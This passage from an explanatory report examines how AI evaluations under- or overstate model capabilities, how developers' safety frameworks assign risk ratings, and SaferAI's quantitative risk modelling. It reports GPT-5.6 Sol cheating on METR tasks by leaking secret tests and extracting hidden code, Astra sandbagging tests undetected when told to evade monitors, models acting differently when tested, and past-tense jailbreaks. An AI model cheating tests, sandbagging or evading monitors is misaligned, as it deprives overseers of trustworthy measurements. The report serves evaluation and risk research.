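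The study's scoring was also generous because it counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had no way to identify it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most tests. On HealthBench, models often produced a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

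A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if the model succeeded by doing the task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

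Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gave the model over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
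| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That is reasonable for an employer who wants working software, but it may underestimate the model, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating attempts as successes credits the model with programming it did not do. Excluding those attempts seems fairer, but it left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

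METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI progress and on test scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its best competitors. This may well be right, but if testers need the trend to interpret a result, they cannot use that result to detect a model's departure from the trend.

The cheating itself might also be evidence of hacking ability, since finding a weakness in a test environment and using it to extract hidden code is close to what an intruder does. But METR had designed its tasks to measure software development, so it had no scale for this skill.

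### Faulty questions

Even when a model answers honestly, a test can understate its ability by rejecting correct answers. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, was for some time one of the best-known programming tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent of them had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set.

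OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise a score without any improvement in skill. The test could therefore understate a model's skill on some problems and overstate it on others, and OpenAI concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The auditors had examined only problems that models tended to fail, so the proportion of faulty checks in the rest is probably lower.

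FrontierMath had errors too, although mathematicians had written its problems specifically to challenge advanced models. In June 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the test, published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all the problems. A better model will not score higher on a problem whose stored answer is wrong, so testers may think the model has reached its limit when errors in the test are holding down its score.

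A wider review, *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025), examined 26 popular tests and listed 57 ways in which a test could mislead its users. For example, developers can run many of the tests as often as they like, which makes it easy to tune a model to them. All 26 tests had a significant weakness in at least one area, such as the correctness of their results or how long they would stay useful. These ratings partly reflect judgement, and five team members who separately scored the same test agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement).

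Faulty test questions are easier to deal with than latent capabilities because auditors can find and fix them. But an audit takes time, and developers may release several models relying on the old scores before it is published.

### From the test to real use

Pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Latent capabilities make a model look weaker than it is, but Bengio and colleagues find that tests often seem to overstate a model's usefulness, because real tasks are more complicated than test questions. On a multiple-choice exam, a model can also pick the correct option using a shortcut that would not help with a practical problem.

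The same test can understate a model's ability in one way and overstate it in another. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed an attack on a simulated company network. The model's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so the test may have understated its ability. But the simulated network lacked some security features that many real ones have, which made it an easier target. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network.

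An analyst cannot assume that these errors cancel out. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 per cent of simulated attacks. It might succeed in 60 per cent with more compute, but in only 5 per cent against a well-defended company. To estimate the danger, the analyst would have to measure both effects, and measuring the second requires realistic targets or evidence from actual attacks. In biology, researchers can test how much a model that scores well on exams helps novices with laboratory work by having them do the work with and without it.

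Other harms can increase while test scores stay about the same. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, but they did about as well on standard tests. In a separate study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong test scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

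Small changes in how people use a model also matter. For example, putting a harmful request in the past tense has got round some models' safety training. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety could differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that nobody could predict the size of the difference from results in one format. A safety result from testing a model as a chatbot may therefore not hold when a customer connects the model to tools and lets it act on its own.

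Some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A model may also behave badly so rarely that testers never see it happen. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 prompts and gets no harmful answer. If each prompt has the same probability p of producing one, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

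p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03 per cent.

If people use the model 100 million times, a failure rate at this bound would produce about 30,000 harmful answers. The true number may be much smaller, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000. The developer would need about 300 million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one expected failure in 100 million uses. If the true rate were one in a million, a test with 10,000 prompts would find no failures 99 times out of 100, but the public would still encounter about 100 failures in 100 million uses.

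Whether this matters depends on how harmful the failure is. An operator can tolerate 30,000 arithmetic errors, but may not be able to tolerate even one set of working instructions for a nerve agent.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to get more information from a test in which nothing goes wrong. Most of them worked at Anthropic, whose models they studied. They estimated the probability that a prompt would produce a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether it had. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe in a single trial, but it is much more dangerous than one refused every time.

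Much of the risk comes from the few most dangerous prompts, and Jones and colleagues found a regular pattern in how likely these prompts are to produce a harmful answer. Suppose only one prompt in n has a probability above Q of producing one. As n grows, −ln Q tends to fall as a power law, shrinking by a constant factor each time n increases tenfold. The team fitted this pattern to the ten most dangerous prompts in a small test and extrapolated it to a larger number of prompts.

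To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Q is 0.01 per cent for one prompt in 100 and 0.1 per cent for one in 1,000. Then −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be 3.9 for one prompt in 100,000, which makes Q about 2 per cent. A developer who had tried only 1,000 prompts could then expect one prompt in 100,000 to produce a harmful answer about once in every 50 attempts.

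The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating and checking many whole answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the most dangerous of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than that, though the probabilities were mostly very small. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

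They also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, generating many full answers to each prompt and searching them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the most dangerous prompt would succeed more than half the time.

This improves on the simple bound, which is 0.03 per cent whether or not the model came close to a harmful answer. An error of a factor of ten is large, but an insurer could still use a forecast with that error. The method does not yet give a margin of error for each forecast, and Jones and colleagues tested it only on deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. Going from 10,000 prompts to 100 million uses would mean extrapolating ten times further.

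The forecasts also depend on people using prompts after release that resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may change their approach when they see how the model responds, and that customers may find new uses for it. A developer can partly correct for this by collecting prompts during a limited release and repeating the forecast. But the new forecast, like a forecast of ability, still covers only harmful answers that somebody has thought to define.

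## What do developers and regulators conclude from the tests?

After testing, a developer must use imperfect scores to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Most leading developers have published a frontier safety framework that sets out in advance how they will decide. Each framework names a few severe dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and defines one or more capability thresholds for each. Reaching some thresholds requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

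### From a score to a category

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal.

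OpenAI compares test results and experts' opinions with this description to decide whether the model fits it. The resulting category describes what the model can do but not how likely anyone is to use it that way. A Critical model on an isolated computer would be in the same category as one that anybody can download, although the downloadable one is far more dangerous.

Some frameworks state the size of the harm they are meant to prevent. OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI uses a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 developers and found that none combined severity with probability to say how much risk the company would accept. This is like a chemical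 plant operator reporting that an accident could kill 200 people but leaving out that the chance of one is one in a million.

### When a developer cannot rule a danger out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. They included classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold for these safeguards, but its policy required them unless the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

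The danger was that the model might help a novice terrorist make a much more destructive weapon than he could without it. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder who had also worked on the 2020 scaling laws, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company thought the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", but did not claim to know it was risky.

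Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not passed it. Anthropic's announcement didn't specify what score would be far enough below the threshold. It is also hard to establish that a model is below the threshold because it may have capabilities that the tests don't reveal.

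OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate a computer for the user. In June 2025, OpenAI had announced preparations because its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, which a model reaches if it can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the system card for ChatGPT agent (the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give such help, but would treat the agent as High as a precaution. The most direct evidence for a lower rating would have been a trial in which novices did no better at the relevant laboratory work with the agent than without it. Such trials are slow, and developers release new models every few months.

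Both companies had a clear damage scenario but no well-grounded probability for it, which is uncertainty in the narrow sense. Their response was sensible, but it makes the ratings harder to interpret. A "High" rating can mean either that testers saw the ability or that they could not rule it out, so a count of models rated "High" would mix the two.

### How GPT-6 Astra became "Critical"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, was Critical in cybersecurity. It had reached this view the night before, after a few days of internal test results and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's actions and reasoning wherever it worked as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still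 described the evidence as preliminary.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages. Astra took control of the software much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in doing so used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found more unknown flaws and combined several into an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

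This was much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for ChatGPT agent, because Astra had produced working attacks. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, because the definition requires success against "many" well-protected systems without saying how many, and the examples it published concern browser software and one operating system. In August, OpenAI also did not say which results would have allowed it to rule the ability out, so a few weeks of failed attacks might not have lowered Astra's rating.

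OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra came out on 3 September, reports that the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors. In other tests, Astra broke safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding about deliberate failure makes a low score weaker evidence that a similar model lacks an ability, so future low ratings need more caution. It doesn't weaken the Critical rating, which rests on successful attacks.

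OpenAI also had to decide whether Astra was safe enough to release, and concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Part of the evidence was a test in which Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a refusal rate is not a probability of harm. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 of them would have about an 83 per cent chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). OpenAI has other layers of protection, including classifiers and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, which should make the real figure much lower. The announcement does not include an estimate of how much lower, or of what chance of severe harm would have been too high for release.

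### The ratings of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that outside evaluators, including METR, tested the model before its release on 22 September 2026. By then, Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

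For CB-2, Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in it. These weaknesses limited its ability to replace scarce human experts. Evidence that Opus 5.5 had overcome them would have changed the rating, but a reader cannot tell how much improvement would have been enough. The comparison also depends on Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.1, which it had made with some uncertainty, according to its *System Card* (2026) for that model.

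Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of cyberattack. It still chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The wider margin also leads its classifiers to block some harmless requests from ordinary users, a problem Anthropic was working to reduce.

In 2026, Anthropic used several phrases to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In February, it called the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work in ways that led to a catastrophe "very low but not negligible". In June, it corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low" to match another section of the document. By September, after Anthropic had disclosed security incidents involving its models, the rating was "low".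 That last change shows that the estimated risk rose, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues for the rating in similar terms. It claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm it could cause. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 per cent and "somewhat likely" to mean 80 per cent would put the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail at 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2 per cent. Another reader could just as reasonably take the phrases to mean 5 and 50 per cent and get 2.5 per cent, more than twelve times as much. The report also lists as a limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with earlier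 models a poor guide.

### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for AI research and development is more precise, a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic said its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, and that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers.

In November 2026, Anthropic's system card for its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, again put the acceleration below a factor of two. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing an estimate of 1.88 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the analysts refitted their model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. A few days earlier, METR had put the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9, though for a different internal model.

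This case comes closest to a calculation, because the threshold is a number and the measurement has a margin of error. The estimate still doesn't determine the rating, which also depends on the burden of proof. An estimate of 1.88 is too low if the evidence must show a factor of at least 2 before a model counts as having reached the threshold. But under the rule that Anthropic applied to Opus 4, a model counts as having reached the threshold until the evidence shows that it is well below, so an interval that extends to 2.28 is enough for the model to count.

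The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. Its policy applies if the company observes "or expects" the acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Mowshowitz thought that current models had already reached the threshold, and found it plausible that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 in some respects to keep the acceleration below a factor of two.

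### What Anthropic's policy and the EU Code accept as an estimate

Anthropic had already acknowledged the limits of its tests in February 2026, when it introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite of its safety framework. It said that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but that it was often very unsure whether they had passed them, because the science of evaluation was not advanced enough to give decisive answers. In biology, its main example, models now passed the quick tests of knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The results of a longer laboratory trial were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out before it ended.

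The new policy relies more on risk reports, in which Anthropic argues its case at length. These reports give outsiders much more to examine than a statement that a model is above or below a threshold. But the thresholds can change. In March 2025 Anthropic added one for help to state weapons programmes, and the August 2026 risk report lists changes to the thresholds for AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. When a threshold's wording changes between two models, a reader cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the second model is more dangerous.

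Regulators in the European Union ask for something closer to a calculation. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Their estimation methods must be at least as good as the state of the art.

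Under the Code, a developer may give its estimate as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, as a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or as a single rating such as "moderate". It can therefore meet the duty to estimate a probability without giving a number. This means developers don't have to invent figures they cannot support, but two of them can report the same "unlikely" and mean probabilities a hundred times apart.

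The Code is stricter about thresholds. Developers must define measurable levels of risk in terms of a model's abilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They must also allow a safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must account for abilities that testers may have failed to bring out, improvements after the assessment, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. A record of past accuracy would be especially useful to a risk analyst, as it has been to weather forecasters. But developers have only a few years of past assessments, and most of the catastrophes those assessments cover have never happened.

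According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A regulator could check a promise to keep successful jailbreaks below 1 per cent, but would find it much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

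### How the frameworks compare with other industries

Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI second with 33 and Cohere last with 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

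The lowest of these "best practice" scores, 39 per cent, was for analysing and evaluating risk, the part of a framework that turns test results into a judgement. Eight of the twelve companies had hardly any numerical thresholds and used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help was meaningful. None set a proper numerical target for its safeguards against misuse. NVIDIA had a formula that multiplied likelihood, severity and observability but did not appear to connect it to any worked-out scenario. No company showed beforehand that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit.

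Anthropic and OpenAI also allowed themselves to consider what competitors do. Anthropic wrote in its framework that it might lower its required safeguards if another company had released a similarly dangerous model without them, since its own model would then add little to the danger. That may be true of each company separately, but under such a provision a competitor's release can make a model "acceptable" without making it any safer.

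These scores involve judgement, and they measure what companies have promised in writing, which may be more or less than what they do. SaferAI also helped write the framework that came third, by the Emirati company G42. The assessment covers Anthropic's policy before version 3.0. The finding that the documents state no probabilities is more reliable than the exact ranking, because anyone can check it by reading them.

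Some of the gaps will be much easier to close than others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes problems that experts do not yet know how to solve, practices that conflict with established risk management, and agreed practices that companies have failed to carry out. A company could decide tomorrow what probability of a disaster it would accept, but showing that a model stays below that probability may require methods that nobody has. The paper also reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and that methods for doing so are immature because a frontier model's abilities depend on the prompts, tools and software that people combine with it.

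### Are safety margins enough without probabilities?

Developers can reply that they don't need a probability to make a good decision. Suppose stronger safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. The safeguards are worth having if the chance of the disaster is above one in 10,000. A developer who is sure the chance is above that threshold can go ahead without knowing whether it is one in 1,000 or one in ten. When leaving out safeguards that were needed would cost far more than adding ones that weren't, it makes sense to apply them early, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025.

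Other fields also use margins that aren't derived from a probability. To set a limit for a food additive, toxicologists have traditionally taken the highest daily dose that did no visible harm to laboratory animals and divided it by 100. They allow a factor of ten for differences between animals and people and another ten for differences among people. The factors are round numbers, but the method has worked well enough that regulators have relied on it for decades.

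The toxicologist, however, measures the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, knows that less is generally safer, and can say that people consume a twentieth of the limit. An AI developer who says that a model is well below CB-2 has no comparable unit. In one exercise, teams of experts worked on research problems with the help of Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing their results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, although no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed the rating.

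The lack of a threshold matters because models improve quickly. Suppose the threshold were 25 working days. Mythos 5.2 would be ten days below it, but another increase of the same proportion would bring the next model to about 27 days. A margin has to cover both the improvement expected before the next test and the errors in the current one. A developer cannot work out either until it has decided what to measure and where the danger begins.

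A developer could meet part of this objection without using probabilities. Before testing a model, it could publish which results would put the model above the threshold, which would put it safely below, and what the developer will do if the results fall in between. Outsiders could then check whether the developer had kept to its own rule and, over several models, whether its margins had been wide enough. This would help only with dangers that already have a threshold. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies' plans to look for kinds of danger they had not yet identified, and every company scored 10 per cent or less.

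## Can test results be turned into a probability of serious harm?

A rating such as "High" or "Critical" describes what a model can do. Safety standards, as Ziosi and colleagues note, define risk by the probability and severity of harm. Getting from a rating to a risk therefore requires estimates of how many people would misuse the ability, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. The most direct attempt so far comes from SaferAI, which also produced the comparison of company frameworks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn a model's test score into a statement such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year". A regulator could compare such a figure with a legal limit, as in American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur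 less than once in a billion flight hours.

### Six steps from a test score to a sum of money

The analyst first chooses scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, SaferAI's lists allowed 560 combinations, so the team kept a few plausible ones, most of which had happened before.

The second step is to break each scenario into four factors:

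expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is often a product too, like the chance of completing all ten steps of the network break-in described earlier. If an intruder has two independent ways in, with 20 and 10 per cent chances of working, the chance that at least one works is 28 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.9).

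Third, the analyst estimates every factor for a world without AI, using incident reports and crime statistics, and asks a specialist to review the figures. To test whether one reviewer was checking them, SaferAI falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities it sent him, and he objected to all three.

In the fourth step, the analyst picks a test whose tasks resemble each stage of the attack and ranks the tasks by difficulty. In the fifth, experts connect the test to the harm by imagining a model that reliably solves one particular task and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. They estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to complete a given stage. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. They discuss their answers and revise them. Repeating this for about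 five tasks produces a curve relating test performance to each factor.

Finally, a computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's stated ranges, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this many times, switching between experts, and the spread of the results is the margin of error.

That margin reflects how unsure the experts feel. A weather forecaster's margin comes from comparing old forecasts with the weather that followed. The fifth step has no such record, because nobody has measured how often criminals succeed with a model that can solve a given puzzle.

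### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. These range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to the most capable states conducting espionage, and include sabotage of infrastructure and ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment.

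The team looked at about two dozen tests and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. In October 2025, the best scores the team used were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. For each scenario, the team compared the damage without AI, with AI at that level, and with AI that could solve every task on both tests.

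Several of the attacks begin with deceiving people, but neither test measures how well a model does this, so the experts had to infer it from puzzles about code.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI invited agreed to take part. Each gave 50 estimates per round for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities, and their disagreement about these three quantities grew with the difficulty of the task. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's should probably state a wide range, but some did this and others hardly did (the correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8). One expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently because he or she had overlooked the baseline.

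For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and asked one human expert to look for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which has both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the simulated one. Murray and colleagues therefore think the simulated results may be too low.

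In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it, and higher still with AI that could solve every task. With the October 2025 AI, expected damage increased most for amateur email fraud. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario.

In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. This was partly because the simulated experts thought unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers, but also partly because the ranges they gave were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline.

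An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose that, without AI, an attack most likely costs the victim $1 million but could cost anything from nothing to $50 million. A common formula for the average, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6, gives $9 million. A simulated expert thinks AI will double the most likely cost to $2 million, and gives a range from $0.5 million to $4 million. The average falls by about three quarters, to $2.1 million, although the expert believes that AI makes a typical attack worse.

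The human estimates also had long tails. More than three quarters of the simulated results were below the average, and a few very costly outcomes accounted for much of the expected damage. The method handles those outcomes worst, because experts give their uncertainty around an average and not their estimates of extremes. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their defences in response.

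Murray and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and advise against using them directly for decisions. They argue that publishing them is still worthwhile because critics can point to the exact estimate they dispute. A numerical prediction is also easier to prove wrong than a claim that AI will "significantly" help criminals. For example, one of the ransomware models predicts that each criminal group will launch many more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and the team expects the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. Even so, it would be hard to say how much of any increase was due to AI, because AI, attackers and defences are all changing at once.

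### Four factors, each within a factor of three

As with the five steps from compute to society, the margin of error depends on whether the errors in different factors are related. In another invented example, 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is

200 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million a year.

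Suppose the analyst's estimate of each of the four factors could be up to three times too high or too low, so that the success rate, for example, could be anywhere from 0.7 to 6 per cent. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and on a logarithmic scale the combined error grows only with the square root of the number of factors. With four factors, it is twice the error in a single factor, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3², or 9, and the damage lies between about $2.2 million and $180 million.

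If the errors all go in the same direction, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, and the damage could be anything from $250,000 to $1.6 billion. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and prevents all of these attacks is worth buying anywhere in the narrower range, but in the wider range it might cost more than the damage it prevents, or far less.

The errors are likely to be related. If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, the analyst will underestimate every factor that depends on its score. Murray and colleagues expect that this source of error would outweigh every other uncertainty in their models if they included it. Criminals will also make more attempts if attacks succeed more often, but the models leave out this connection.

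Shared errors affect comparisons less than absolute estimates. If an analyst counts twice as many criminal groups as there are, the estimates of damage with and without AI will both be twice too high, but their ratio will still be correct. SaferAI is therefore more confident in using its results to decide which defences to improve first than in using them to estimate damage in dollars. But a legal limit on risk would be an absolute number, so a regulator couldn't determine from a ratio alone whether a model was within it.

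### What nuclear engineers can count

SaferAI borrowed much of its method from nuclear power, where engineers have calculated the probability of accidents since the 1970s. The engineers start from an event such as a broken pipe and follow what happens if each safety system works or fails. Many of the probabilities come from maintenance records. If a type of pump has failed to start 20 times in 10,000 attempts, its failure rate is about 0.2 per cent, and engineers can calculate the margin of error from the number of attempts. They also have the reactor's drawings, so they can trace which systems share a power supply.

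Nuclear engineers use expert judgement too, especially for events that have rarely or never happened, but they can combine it with records of thousands of component failures. AI analysts have no comparable record for the stages of an AI-assisted attack, and they cannot infer a model's abilities from its design.

Even with these advantages, the early calculations of reactor risk were incomplete. In 1975, an American study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1978, a review for the US nuclear regulator concluded that the study had greatly understated its margin of error. The next year, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had considered small leaks, but their work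 on human error dealt mostly with operators forgetting to do something, and much less with operators misunderstanding an accident and taking actions that make it worse.

Other accidents had a cause that disabled several safety systems at once. Suppose a power station has two emergency generators, each of which fails in one emergency in 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail in one emergency in 10,000. But if one emergency in 1,000 is a flood that disables both, they will both fail in about one emergency in 900, and making each generator more reliable will barely reduce that rate.

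In 2011, a tsunami at Fukushima flooded most of the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. By then, the world's nuclear power stations had operated for a total of about 14,500 reactor-years, and five large reactors had melted down, including those at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. That is about one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, seven times the rate Rasmussen estimated. The comparison is a little unfair, since he had studied two American reactors and three of the five meltdowns came from one wave. However, a calculation that treats each reactor separately leaves out the possibility that one wave could destroy three.

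Engineers have since added fires, floods and operators' mistaken decisions to their models, often because an accident had shown that they mattered. The kind of model SaferAI uses can include an extra term, called a leak, for the chance that the harm happens through a cause the analyst has not listed. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledged that they had not included every route to a successful attack. Setting a realistic value would require a record of attacks that had succeeded by unlisted routes. Even then, the leak term would not cover a type of harm missing from all nine models.

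### A trial with 153 novices

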